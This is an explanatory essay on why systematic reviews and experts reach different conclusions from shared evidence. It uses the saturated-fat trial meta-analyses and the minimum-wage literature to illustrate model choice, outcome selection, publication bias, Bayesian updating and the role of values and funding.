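When studies conflict, doctors and lawmakers often turn to a systematic review. Reviewers use stated rules to search for every study on a question and usually pool the results in a meta-analysis. They still have to decide which studies to include, which outcome to measure, which statistical model to use and how large an effect must be to matter. Reviewers who decide differently can give opposite advice based on much the same evidence.

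The statistical model is the choice that readers are least likely to notice. A fixed-effect model assumes every trial estimates one true effect, so a large, precise trial gets nearly all the weight. A random-effects model assumes the true effect differs between trials, so it gives small trials more weight. Suppose a large trial finds a relative risk of 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) and a small one finds 0.70 (0.52 to 0.94). The fixed-effect model gives the small trial 10 percent of the weight, for a pooled result of 0.96 (0.88 to 1.06). The usual random-effects model gives it 42 percent, for a result of 0.86 (0.61 to 1.22). The first result suggests the treatment does little, while the second is compatible with a large benefit or some harm.

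### Three reviews of the saturated fat trials

*Reduction in saturated fat intake for cardiovascular disease* (Hooper, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It concluded that eating less saturated fat for at least two years causes "a potentially important reduction in combined cardiovascular events". *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that reducing saturated fat cannot be recommended at present. *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) found little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk of heart disease, but possibly important benefits for people at high risk.

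The table shows their relative risks for people who ate less saturated fat. The figures for Hooper's review come from Mansfeldt and colleagues.

| | Hooper | Yamada | Steen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 15 | 9 | 17 |
| Participants | 56,675 | 13,532 | 66,337 |
| Combined cardiovascular events | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | not pooled | not given |
| Coronary events | 0.83 (0.68 to 1.01) | 0.85 (0.65 to 1.11) | not given |
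| Heart attacks | not given | 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02) | 0.86 (0.70 to 1.06), nonfatal only |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 0.95 (0.80 to 1.12) | 0.94 (0.75 to 1.19) | 0.93 (0.77 to 1.11) |
| All deaths | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) | 1.01 (0.89 to 1.14) | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.06) |

Yamada's and Steen's estimates for heart attacks are almost equal. They may be even closer, because Yamada's team pooled odds ratios, which are slightly further from 1 than relative risks. If 10 percent of the control group has a heart attack, an odds ratio of 0.85 corresponds to a relative risk of 0.86.

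The agreement is surprising, because the largest trial in each review is wholly or mostly missing from the other. The Women's Health Initiative supplied 86 percent of the participants in Hooper's review, but Yamada's team left it out because its diet targeted total fat, not saturated fat. They also left out four smaller studies from Hooper's review, including one of skin cancer patients that had no data on heart disease or deaths. The Minnesota Coronary Experiment supplied 9,057 of the participants in Yamada's review, or 67 percent. Hooper's team required trials to last at least two years, and their review has only about 7,800 participants outside the Women's Health Initiative, too few to include everyone Yamada's team counted from Minnesota.

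The choice of outcome mattered more. Combined cardiovascular events include deaths, heart attacks, strokes, angina, heart failure, irregular heartbeat and unplanned operations. Counting all of these gives more events and a narrower confidence interval, which is why Hooper's team found a statistically significant effect. Mansfeldt and colleagues object that such a broad outcome mixes conditions that may have different causes. Yamada's team wanted to avoid doubtful diagnoses, such as chest pain without changes on an electrocardiogram, so they chose cardiovascular death as their main outcome. There is seldom doubt about whether a patient has died, but deaths are less frequent than other events, so the estimate is less precise.

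Even summaries of a single review can give opposite impressions. Cardiovascular Business' *Modifying saturated fat intake helps decrease risk of cardiovascular events by 21%* presented Hooper's result as good news. (The relative risk of 0.83 in the table corresponds to a 17 percent reduction. Hooper and colleagues published versions in May and August 2020, which may explain the difference.) A summary for American family doctors listed the diet's benefits as "No one was helped", meaning that the diet had prevented no deaths, heart attacks or strokes. But the summary's text reported 17 fewer combined events per 1,000 people, which means 59 people would have to follow the diet for about four years to prevent one event.

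"No one was helped" misreads the evidence because the summary treated every result that was not statistically significant as no effect. The relative risk for coronary events is 0.83, the same as for the combined events, but the upper limit of its confidence interval is 1.01 instead of 0.98, partly because there were fewer coronary events. The data are compatible with no effect on coronary disease, but also with a reduction of almost a third.

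Yamada and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that their results for heart attacks and coronary events "suggest a trend toward effectiveness". They still advise against recommending that people restrict saturated fat, because the trend could be due to chance, none of the nine trials had a low risk of bias, and only one included people taking statins. They think such advice needs proof from trials. Someone who thinks the LDL evidence already justifies the advice could accept every number in their review and ask instead for proof that the advice is useless.

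Hooper's result has weaknesses too. Mansfeldt and colleagues point out that it was no longer significant among the trials that had succeeded in reducing saturated fat, and that only one of the nine planned outcomes was significant. But trials with larger falls in cholesterol had larger reductions in cardiovascular events, as the diet-heart hypothesis predicts. Yamada's team found no similar pattern with the difference in saturated fat intake, though they had only nine trials.

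### How large a benefit matters

Steen's team did not ask only whether an effect was statistically significant. Before judging the benefits, they set thresholds of importance: 5 fewer deaths or 10 fewer nonfatal events per 1,000 people over five years. Whether the diet passes depends on how likely people are to fall ill without it:

events prevented per 1,000 people = 1,000 × risk without the diet × (1 − RR)

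With a relative risk of 0.86, the diet prevents 2.8 heart attacks among 1,000 people whose five-year risk is 2 percent (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.14), and 14 among 1,000 people whose risk is 10 percent.

| Five-year risk of a nonfatal heart attack | Prevented per 1,000 at RR 0.86 | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.8 | 6 prevented to 1.2 caused |
| 5 percent | 7 | 15 prevented to 3 caused |
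| 10 percent | 14 | 30 prevented to 6 caused |
| 20 percent | 28 | 60 prevented to 12 caused |

The benefit passes the threshold of 10 once the risk exceeds about 7 percent. Steen's "high risk" is well above that, at more than 20 to 30 percent according to the American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals*. Hooper's team found that the relative effect did not vary with baseline risk. The same percentage reduction prevents more heart attacks in a high-risk group because more would otherwise occur, so the conclusions for low and high risk can differ even if saturated fat affects both groups the same way.

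The threshold is a judgment about what is worth an individual's trouble. A health ministry might set it lower, which would change the advice drawn from the same data. Among 10 million people at 2 percent risk, a reduction of 2.8 per 1,000 means 28,000 fewer heart attacks in five years.

Here too, the result depends on what replaces the saturated fat. Steen's team found a relative risk of 0.75 (0.58 to 0.99) for nonfatal heart attacks in trials that mainly replaced it with polyunsaturated fat. At that relative risk, the benefit passes the threshold for people whose risk is as low as 4 percent. The team gave this difference between replacements moderate credibility because chance could fairly easily have produced it.

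Two British nutrition professors criticized the review in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake*. Nita Forouhi of Cambridge objected to the five-year period because doctors usually assess risk over ten years. If risk stayed constant, ten years would roughly double the number of heart attacks prevented, which would move some people above a fixed threshold. Forouhi also objected to including the Women's Health Initiative, in which carbohydrate mostly replaced the fat. Tom Sanders of King's College London, who declared ties to the charity HEART UK and the Malaysian Palm Oil Board, noted that most of the trials date from the 1960s and 1970s, when saturated fat supplied 18 to 20 percent of calories. It now supplies 11 to 13 percent, so people have less to cut, and the trials are a doubtful guide to the benefit of further reductions.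 Sanders still favors low intake for the whole population.

### A review of 32 reviews

Mansfeldt and colleagues tried to resolve such differences by reviewing the reviews. They found 23 reviews of observational studies and nine of trials, and classified each one's findings on saturated fat as harmful, neutral, beneficial or mixed. Most were neutral. Of the nine trial reviews, three found that people who ate less saturated fat had significantly less heart disease or fewer cardiovascular events, and none found significantly fewer deaths. Three observational reviews linked saturated fat to fewer strokes, which Mansfeldt and colleagues attribute to East Asian populations.

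Counting verdicts in this way can hide an effect that the reviews consistently suggest. Suppose that cutting saturated fat reduces heart attacks by 15 percent. A review as precise as Yamada's would find a statistically significant reduction only about 42 percent of the time, so the most likely verdict would be "neutral" even though the diet works. A count of neutral verdicts is therefore no evidence that the effect is zero. Seven of the nine trial reviews estimate the effect on coronary disease, heart attacks or cardiovascular events, and six of those estimates favor eating less saturated fat. These six reviews share many trials, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

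The neutral conclusions about deaths are more informative because most of those estimates are close to 1, but the trials are still compatible with the modest reduction in deaths that the LDL argument predicts.

People with different views on saturated fat wrote the overview. Renata Micha coauthored the 2010 meta-analysis that found a benefit from replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. Robert Eckel was lead author on the 2013 guideline in which the American Heart Association recommended limiting saturated fat to 5 to 6 percent of calories. Ronald Krauss argued in a published debate against advising people to eat as little saturated fat as possible. Nina Teicholz earns royalties from a book on saturated fat and directs the Nutrition Coalition, an advocacy group that paid for part of the work. Their different views may explain why the overview both questions a universal limit and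 supports replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

Steen's review is not among the 32 because it appeared in December 2025, after Mansfeldt and colleagues had searched the literature in March. Under their rules, it might have counted as mixed because it found saturated fat neutral in general but harmful compared with polyunsaturated fat.

### Two counts of the minimum wage studies

Summaries of the minimum wage studies differ just as much. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected the published American studies since 1992 and looked for the estimates that best represented each study's conclusions. They asked researchers to identify these estimates for 66 papers and received answers for 57. Of the 121 estimates they collected, 79.3 percent were negative, meaning that employment fell. Negative and statistically significant estimates made up 47.9 percent of the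 total, and positive and significant ones made up 4.1 percent. When they took one estimate per study, 75.8 percent were negative. They concluded that the research points strongly to job losses among less-skilled workers.

Dube and Zipperer described the effect on jobs as fairly modest, based on the median own-wage elasticity (OWE) of −0.13 in the 72 published studies they reviewed. The OWE was above −0.4 in 71 percent of the studies, including some where it was positive, and below −0.8 in 17 percent.

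Both summaries can be correct, because the first concerns the direction of the effect and the second concerns its size, which can't be inferred from the share of negative estimates alone. Suppose the true OWE is −0.13 everywhere, and chance scatters the estimates around it with a standard deviation of 0.16. About 79 percent of the estimates will be negative, although the effect is small. If the true OWE were −1.3 and the scatter ten times as large, 79 percent would still be negative, but low-paid workers as a group would lose money.

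The two teams also counted different studies. Dube and Zipperer compared the published American studies in their review with those in a later version of Neumark and Shirley's data.

| Studies | Number | Number with a positive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In both collections | 36 | 13 (Dube and Zipperer) or 14 (Neumark and Shirley) |
| Only in Neumark and Shirley's | 33 | 5 |
| Only in Dube and Zipperer's | 20 | 10 |

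The teams agreed on the sign of the estimate in 33 of the 36 studies that both included, so nearly all of their disagreement about direction comes from studies that only one team included. Across both collections, about two-thirds of the 89 studies have negative estimates.

Dube and Zipperer excluded 31 of the 33 studies missing from their review because these had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. Their rule requires a study to find a statistically significant rise in pay. This is reasonable for measuring an own-wage elasticity (OWE), which can't be calculated without the change in pay. It also guards against blaming the minimum wage for job losses where it never raised anyone's wages. But some researchers did not analyze wages, so a missing estimate does not mean that pay stayed the same. Because the excluded studies mostly find negative effects on employment, leaving them out makes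 the literature look more favorable to minimum wages.

Neumark and Shirley's count includes these studies but is a poor guide to the size of the effects, because it mixes different kinds of elasticity. Dube and Zipperer give the example of an OWE of −0.14 from one study and an elasticity of −0.07 from another, which measured how employment in the entire workforce responds to the minimum wage. If a one percent increase in the minimum wage raises the average pay of all workers by only 0.1 percent, the second figure corresponds to an OWE of −0.7, five times as large as the first.

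The results also vary with the workers studied. In Neumark and Shirley's data, the median elasticity was −0.029 for low-wage industries and −0.145 for workers whose earlier pay showed an increase would affect them directly. They suggest that restaurants replace less-skilled workers with more-skilled ones, so the least skilled can lose jobs without an equal fall in total restaurant employment. Dube and Zipperer found a median OWE of 0.02 in 21 studies that covered most of the workers a minimum wage affects. Some of these studies count all low-wage jobs, so they can miss this kind of replacement. Studies that follow people already in work miss those who never get hired.

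The teams also disagree about whether the findings have changed over time. Dube and Zipperer report a median OWE of −0.45 for studies from 2000 to 2009 and 0.00 for those since 2020, and suggest giving newer studies more weight because methods have improved. Neumark and Shirley, whose search ended in 2020, found no trend toward zero. They weighted every study equally, as Dube and Zipperer did in calculating their median, so neither summary can show which research designs are trustworthy, which was the issue in the dispute over bordering counties.

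### Studies that never appear

Even a review that includes every published study can be misleading if researchers and journals favor certain results, a problem called publication bias. Researchers may leave a result unpublished because it shows no significant effect, or try different statistical models until one does.

In 1995, David Card and Alan Krueger tested for publication bias in 15 older minimum-wage studies that followed national employment over time. *Time Series Minimum Wage Literature*, a teaching page from the research transparency program BITSS, explains their reasoning. A t-ratio is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is usually significant when the t-ratio is about 2 or more in size. Four times as much data halves the standard error, so the t-ratio should double if the effect is real and stays the same. Later studies had more years of data, yet their t-ratios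 tended to be smaller, and many were close to 2. Card and Krueger thought the most likely explanation was that economists expected job losses and had searched for specifications that showed significant ones. They also considered whether the effect had weakened over time.

Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008), in *Publication Selection Bias in Minimum-Wage Research*, pointed out a flaw in the test. If minimum wages have no effect, t-ratios will not grow with sample size, whether or not there is publication bias. They used another test, which relies on small studies needing large estimates to reach significance.

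An example shows how it works. Suppose the true elasticity is −0.05, and journals publish every significantly negative result but only 30 percent of the others. Among small studies with a standard error of 0.10, the published estimates will average about −0.077. Among large studies with a standard error of 0.02, they will average about −0.056. Researchers can fit a line through the published results:

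estimate = corrected effect + bias × standard error

They then take the value where the standard error is zero, as it would be in an infinitely large study. Doucouliagos and Stanley applied this to 1,474 estimates from 64 American studies. The simple average was −0.190, but the corrected effect was −0.01 or indistinguishable from zero, depending on the version of the analysis.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, found less bias in newer research. They used about 1,000 estimates from 37 studies that appeared after 2000 to estimate directly how the chance of publication depends on a result. Insignificant results were about 30 percent as likely to be published as findings of significant job losses, compared with 3 percent in laboratory experiments in economics. Correcting for this reduced the average elasticity from −0.041 to −0.018, still statistically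 different from zero. A later meta-analysis of studies worldwide found a bias toward job losses in developed countries but not in developing ones, according to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025).

All these corrections assume that precise and imprecise studies would find the same effect if journals published everything. Neumark and Shirley doubt this. A better research design may use less of the data and so give a truer estimate with a larger standard error. If the truer estimates are more negative, the pattern will look like publication bias. Dube and Zipperer make the same point about precision, though they believe better designs tend to show smaller job losses. Several methods detect publication bias, so the evidence for some bias is fairly good, but the size of the correction depends on which studies one trusts.

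There are so few diet trials that a single missing one can change a review. Yamada's team found no sign of publication bias among their nine trials, but nine are too few for a reliable test. Frantz published the main Minnesota results 16 years after the trial ended, so a review written in 1988 would have lacked the trial that accounts for two-thirds of the participants in Yamada's review.

### From shared evidence to different limits

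Official bodies have to turn this evidence into advice. The table shows their limits on saturated fat, converted to grams for a person who eats 2,000 calories a day.

| Body | Limit, as a share of calories | Grams a day |
|---|---|---|
| US Dietary Guidelines, 2025–2030 | under 10 percent | 22 |
| American Heart Association | 6 percent | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 11 percent | 24 |
| European Food Safety Authority | "as low as possible" | no number |

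Mansfeldt and colleagues put the British limit on fat at 11 percent, while Forouhi puts it at under 10 percent. These may be almost the same limit, because fat that supplies 11 percent of the calories in food supplies a smaller share of total calories when alcohol is included.

No trial has determined which limit on saturated fat is right. The reviews compare people who ate less of it with people who ate more, and few trials tested one low level against another. In the 2022 review of cohort studies, people who got more than 10 percent of their calories from saturated fat had the same risk of coronary disease as people who got less (relative risk 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.14), but a somewhat higher risk of death from any cause (1.09, 1.01 to 1.18).

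The stricter limits depend more on the evidence about LDL cholesterol. Based on WHO figures from feeding experiments, cutting saturated fat from 10 to 6 percent of calories and replacing it with polyunsaturated fat would lower LDL by about 0.22 mmol/L. If this prevents as much disease as an equal reduction from a statin, it would prevent about 5 percent of heart attacks and related events over five years, an effect too small for the existing trials to detect. LDL also doesn't start to rise at 6, 10 or 11 percent, so someone who accepts the LDL argument can reasonably want intake as low as possible, but a body that sets a limit has to weigh further benefit against what people are willing to eat.

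Specialists also dispute how the US government prepares its guidelines. Mansfeldt and colleagues cite two articles, from 2021 and 2022, that questioned how well earlier editions had reviewed the evidence. Six of the overview's thirteen authors had helped write at least one of those articles, so the overview is not independent support for that criticism. Mansfeldt and colleagues now question whether the evidence supports any universal limit, while Forouhi thinks it is premature to change the British one.

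## Prior beliefs and values: why the same evidence leaves people apart

Two researchers can read the same studies, accept every number in them and still draw different conclusions. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained one reason early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis makes predictions only in combination with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but in Duhem's words the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed."

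The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and doubted that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried the same approach when Mercury strayed, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. This time the error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity replaced.

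A study that compares employment in two states after one raises its minimum wage tests the claim that minimum wages cut jobs, but it also assumes that employment in the two states would otherwise have followed parallel trends. If the study finds no job losses, an economist can reject either the claim or the assumption. Some scholars conclude that politics and careers must then determine what scientists believe. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that evidence can still make some conclusions more reasonable than others, even if it doesn't force a single one.

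### A surprising result and Bayes' rule

When a result conflicts with a hypothesis, Bayes' rule shows how much to doubt the hypothesis and how much to doubt the method. A person lists the possible explanations, multiplies the prior probability of each by the chance that it would have produced the result, and rescales the products to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose an economist named Ada thinks there is a 90 percent chance that minimum wages cut jobs, and her colleague Ben puts it at 10 percent. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that a new research design is reliable. A reliable design gives the correct result 90 percent of the time, while an unreliable one gives a result of "no effect" 90 percent of the time, whatever the truth is. A study using this design then reports no effect.

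| Possibility | Chance of a "no effect" report | Ada before | Ada's product | Ben before | Ben's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses, reliable design | 10% | 45% | 4.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Job losses, unreliable design | 90% | 45% | 40.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| No losses, reliable design | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 45% | 40.5% |
| No losses, unreliable design | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 54% | 100% | 86% |

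Ada's belief in job losses falls to 45 ÷ 54, or 83 percent, while her trust in the design falls from 50 percent to 9 ÷ 54, or 17 percent. Ben's belief falls to 5 ÷ 86, or 6 percent, and his trust in the design barely changes, at about 48 percent. Both have applied the rule correctly, but Ada has mostly attributed the result to a faulty method.

A second "no effect" report lowers Ada only to 82 percent, and further reports leave her there. Ben settles at 5 percent. The reports rule out only one possibility, that jobs are lost and the design is reliable. The other three all predict "no effect" 90 percent of the time, so more reports don't change their relative probabilities. Unlimited data from this design would only halve the odds, from 9:1 to 4.5:1 for Ada and from 1:9 to 1:18 for Ben. If both had been certain that the design was reliable, each report would have divided their odds by nine,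 and three reports would have brought Ada down to about 1 percent.

Ada would learn more from a different design. If its possible faults are unrelated to the old one's, and she again gives it a 50 percent chance of being reliable, a long run of "no effect" reports halves her odds again. Two such designs lower her probability to 69 percent, and four lower it to 36 percent. Designs that share a fault would not keep halving her odds in this way.

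### Disagreement that survives unlimited data

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a person who follows Bayes' rule will eventually learn the truth from informative data, provided they did not rule it out at the start. Two such people who see the same data should therefore end up agreeing, provided both know how the data relate to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, worked out what happens when the two people are slightly unsure of that relationship.

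In their model, two people see the same endless series of signals, such as study results. Each state of the world produces the signals with a fixed frequency, which neither person knows for certain. Both give every state some probability, and both consider every frequency possible, though perhaps very unlikely. Each person's final belief then follows from this formula:

final odds = prior odds × (probability density of the observed frequency if there are job losses ÷ its density if there are none)

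The densities are the ones the person assigned before seeing any data. In Ada and Ben's simpler case, the ratio in brackets was one half for both. The formula always includes the prior odds, so people who start with different odds generally still disagree after seeing the data.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a small doubt about how the signals work can leave two people in substantial disagreement. For any model in which both are certain how the signals work, there are nearby beliefs, as close to certainty as one likes, that leave both almost sure they will end up disagreeing substantially. If their priors differ, they will still disagree whatever frequency they observe.

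Suppose Ada expects 75 percent of the signals to point to the truth and Ben expects 76 percent. Each is nearly certain that their estimate is off by less than half a point, but allows a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing. If 75 percent do point to the truth, Ada becomes almost certain of the truth. That figure is outside the range Ben expected, so he decides that the signals mean nothing and goes back to his prior belief.

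The theorem covers only some kinds of small doubt. In one family of models, where the two people expect slightly different frequencies, the outcome depends on how quickly the probabilities they assign fall at frequencies far from the expected one. Large disagreement survives if the probabilities fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but vanishes as the doubt shrinks if they fall as fast as in a bell curve. So lasting disagreement does not prove that anyone is irrational, but the theorem does not show that any particular dispute is rational either. It also assumes that the signals keep coming from the same process, whereas researchers can invent new study designs.

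### Trust in LDL or in counts of heart attacks

Some specialists on saturated fat rely on evidence about its effect on LDL cholesterol. Others think LDL is a substitute measure that can mislead, so they want trials that count heart attacks and deaths.

The Minnesota trial should barely change either group's mind. Suppose its 517 deaths were evenly split. If the diet reduces deaths by 7 percent, as the LDL evidence predicts, that result is about 0.7 times as likely as it would be if the diet did nothing. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the benefit should drop to 86 percent, and someone who was 10 percent sure should drop to 7 percent.

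People who distrust substitute measures such as LDL can cite torcetrapib, which Pfizer tested in 15,067 patients. The drug lowered LDL by 25 percent and raised HDL by 72 percent, but deaths were 58 percent higher than in the control group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. Defenders of the LDL evidence blame the drug's other effects, which included higher blood pressure. They add that ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower LDL in different ways from statins, do prevent heart attacks. As Duhem would have expected, the two sides disagree about whether the theory or an assumption about the test was wrong. The successful drugs make it more plausible that torcetrapib's other effects were to blame, but a change of diet can also have effects beyond its effect on LDL.

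### Two models of the labor market

In the minimum wage dispute, prior beliefs come largely from two models of how employers set pay. Suppose a restaurant's first worker brings in $20 an hour, the second $19, and each further worker a dollar less than the one before.

In a competitive market, the restaurant can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage, say $9. It stops at the twelfth worker, who brings in exactly $9. If the law sets a minimum of $12, the last three workers bring in less than they cost, and employment falls to nine.

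Under monopsony, the restaurant has to raise pay to attract more people. Suppose six will work there for $9 an hour, and to hire each additional worker the restaurant must pay everyone another dollar an hour. A seventh would cost $10 in wages plus $1 more for each of the other six, or $16, but would bring in only $14, so the restaurant stops at six. With a minimum wage of $12, it has to pay everyone $12 anyway, so an extra worker no longer raises the pay of the rest. Nine people are willing to work for $12, the ninth brings in $12, and the restaurant hires all nine.

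| Minimum wage | Workers, competitive market | Workers, monopsony |
|---|---|---|
| None (both pay $9) | 12 | 6 |
| $12 | 9 | 9 |
| $15 | 6 | 6 |
| $17 | 4 | 4 |

Even an economist who believes employers have monopsony power expects job losses if the minimum wage is high enough, in this case above $15. The models' predictions differ most for moderate increases.

Comments from economists on the Kent Clark Center's panels illustrate these beliefs. Lubos Pastor compared a $15 minimum wage with a $15 minimum price for a cup of coffee, which would make people buy less coffee. Caroline Hoxby took high unemployment among low-skilled workers as a sign that their wages were already too high for the market. Richard Thaler wrote, "Yes, I know the Econ 101 answer," but thought the evidence pointed to a small effect or none.

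When studies find only small job losses, an economist can keep the competitive model by changing another assumption. McKenzie (2025), in *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?*, argues that employers make up for higher wages by cutting benefits and demanding more work, so covered workers can end up worse off even if few lose their jobs. Researchers can test this explanation by measuring benefits and workloads, and McKenzie cites several studies that support it. He also estimates that more than 95 percent of published studies find job losses, well above the 79 percent in Neumark and Shirley's count of negative estimates.

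Wiltshire, McPherson and Reich (2023), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, interpret their results through the monopsony model. They studied fast food in 47 large counties of California and New York where the minimum wage had reached at least $15 by early 2022. Employment rose, with an own-wage elasticity of +0.69, and it rose more where no city had set its own higher minimum. Fewer restaurant workers left their jobs, and wages at McDonald's grew faster than the price of a Big Mac, which suggests that the restaurants had profits to give up.

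A skeptic can question the study's correction for the pandemic, which hit these counties harder than the comparison counties. Wiltshire and colleagues reply that the job gains also appear without the correction, starting in the third quarter of 2021. Lower turnover is weak evidence for monopsony, because under most models better pay gives people a reason to stay. The job gains are stronger evidence, since the simple competitive model does not predict them.

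### What economists say in surveys

In a 1978 survey, 90 percent of the American Economic Association members polled agreed that minimum wages cause job losses among low-wage workers, according to FEE's *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021). *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) found only moderate agreement among 1,436 members that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers.

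Recent survey results differ widely, partly because respondents were given different statements. The first three rows below come from the panel whose votes the Kent Clark Center publishes, and the last comes from *A Survey of US Economists on a $15 Federal Minimum Wage* (Corder, 2022).

| Year | Statement | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 34% | 32% | 24% |
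| 2015 | $15 by 2020 would substantially lower low-wage employment | 26% | 24% | 38% |
| 2021 | $15 would lower low-wage employment in many states | 45% | 14% | 33% |
| 2022 | $15 would reduce the number of jobs held by people under 20 | 75% | 22% | 3% |

The 2021 statement left out the word "substantially", so economists who expected a tiny loss could agree with it. Abhijit Banerjee asked in a comment whether a doubling of wages with a 1 percent fall in employment would count as a yes or a no. FEE, which opposes minimum wages, correctly says that 76 percent of the panelists who took a side expected job losses, but it leaves out the third of the panel who were uncertain.

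The choice of respondents also matters. Corder ran the 2022 survey for the Employment Policies Institute, the think tank that Richard Berman ran, and 160 of the 686 economists he invited replied. The institute repeated the survey in 2026 with 166 economists. According to The Washington Stand's *Survey of Economists Finds Solid Opposition to Huge Minimum Wage Hikes* (2026), 74 percent expected a $15 minimum wage to reduce the number of jobs for young, entry-level workers. In that survey, 23 percent of respondents called themselves libertarians, whereas most respondents to Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez's survey were moderate or liberal.

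### Facts and values

In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed specialists at 40 leading American universities to test Friedman's view that policy disputes are mainly about facts. The specialists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates of economic effects.

Corder's figures also show that a factual belief does not determine a policy position. Of his respondents, 75 percent expected a $15 minimum wage to reduce jobs for young people, but only 62 percent opposed it. At least 13 percent therefore expected these job losses but did not oppose the increase.

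The 2013 panelists also judged whether a $9 minimum wage would be desirable; 47 percent thought so and 11 percent did not. Joseph Altonji expected a small loss of jobs but thought low-skilled workers would earn more on average. Robert Hall knew of natural experiments that had shown no job losses, but objected that somewhat more skilled workers would gain at the expense of the least skilled. They disagreed partly about whose gains and losses matter most, which they cannot determine from any employment study.

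Republican and Democratic voters differ on both questions. In a March poll (Napolitan News Service, 2026), 61 percent of Republicans and 26 percent of Democrats said that raising the minimum wage reduces the number of jobs. A higher minimum wage mattered more than extra entry-level jobs to 33 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. The gap is larger on the factual question, as Friedman would have predicted, but some voters may choose the facts that suit the policy they already prefer.

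In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. Some are questions of value, and others are factual but impractical to answer. Weinberg calculated that detecting the genetic effect of a very low dose of radiation directly would take about eight billion mice. The randomized minimum wage experiment that needs 340 states is also trans-scientific in this second sense. Weinberg thought scientists should tell the public which questions their science cannot answer.

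Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that nature is complicated enough for each side to find sound research that fits its values, so more research gives both sides more to argue with. A technical argument then replaces the political one. Sarewitz recommended that people first debate their values openly, then use research to pursue the goals they have agreed on. McKenzie similarly suspects that the steady supply of minimum wage studies is partly why opponents have not moved closer together.

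Sarewitz's argument fits the politics of the minimum wage better than the science. The teams studying California's fast-food minimum wage now disagree about whether employment fell by roughly 0.3 or 3.5 percent. Either estimate rules out the most extreme predictions, though advocates on both sides can still quote the one they prefer.

### Funding and ideology

Money can also influence what researchers conclude. In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007), Lenard Lesser and colleagues examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. Among the experiments, 37 percent of those without industry money reached an unfavorable conclusion, while none of those fully funded by industry did. Nicholas Chartres and colleagues pooled a larger set of such comparisons in 2016 and found a weaker pattern, with industry-funded studies 1.31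 times as likely as others to reach a favorable conclusion (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). Companies may also choose to fund studies likely to turn out well, so even a clear difference would not prove that money changed anyone's analysis.

The best-known case involves saturated fat. Cristin Kearns and colleagues reported in 2016 that the sugar industry had secretly paid Harvard researchers, including Mark Hegsted, for a 1967 review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and blamed fat and cholesterol instead. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in *Science* in 2018 that such funding was normal at the time and that the researchers already held these views, which would mean the money helped spread their opinion but didn't create it.

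There is more evidence about ideology in economics. For *Political Language in Economics*, Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu trained a computer model to predict economists' politics from the wording of their papers. They report that economists' estimates of the same quantity tend to differ in the direction that suits their predicted politics. A similar gap appeared among teams analyzing immigration data. The correlation does not show whether the politics or the findings came first. An economist who keeps finding that minimum wages do no harm may move to the left as a result.

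### How much of the disagreement is avoidable

Some scholars think researchers could avoid much of this disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who follow Bayes' rule and start from the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". Once each knows the other's conclusion, and knows that the other knows theirs, their conclusions must match. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used such results to argue that most lasting disagreements are not honest, because people favor their own judgment without good reason. Their argument depends on a shared prior, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that even unlimited data may not produce one.

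Psychologists have direct evidence of bias. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies with opposite results. Students thought the study that agreed with them was better done, whichever method it used. This alone does not prove bias, because Ada's trust in the design would also have risen, to 89 percent, if it had reported job losses. But the students also said they had become more convinced of their original views, whereas Ada and Ben moved in the same direction.

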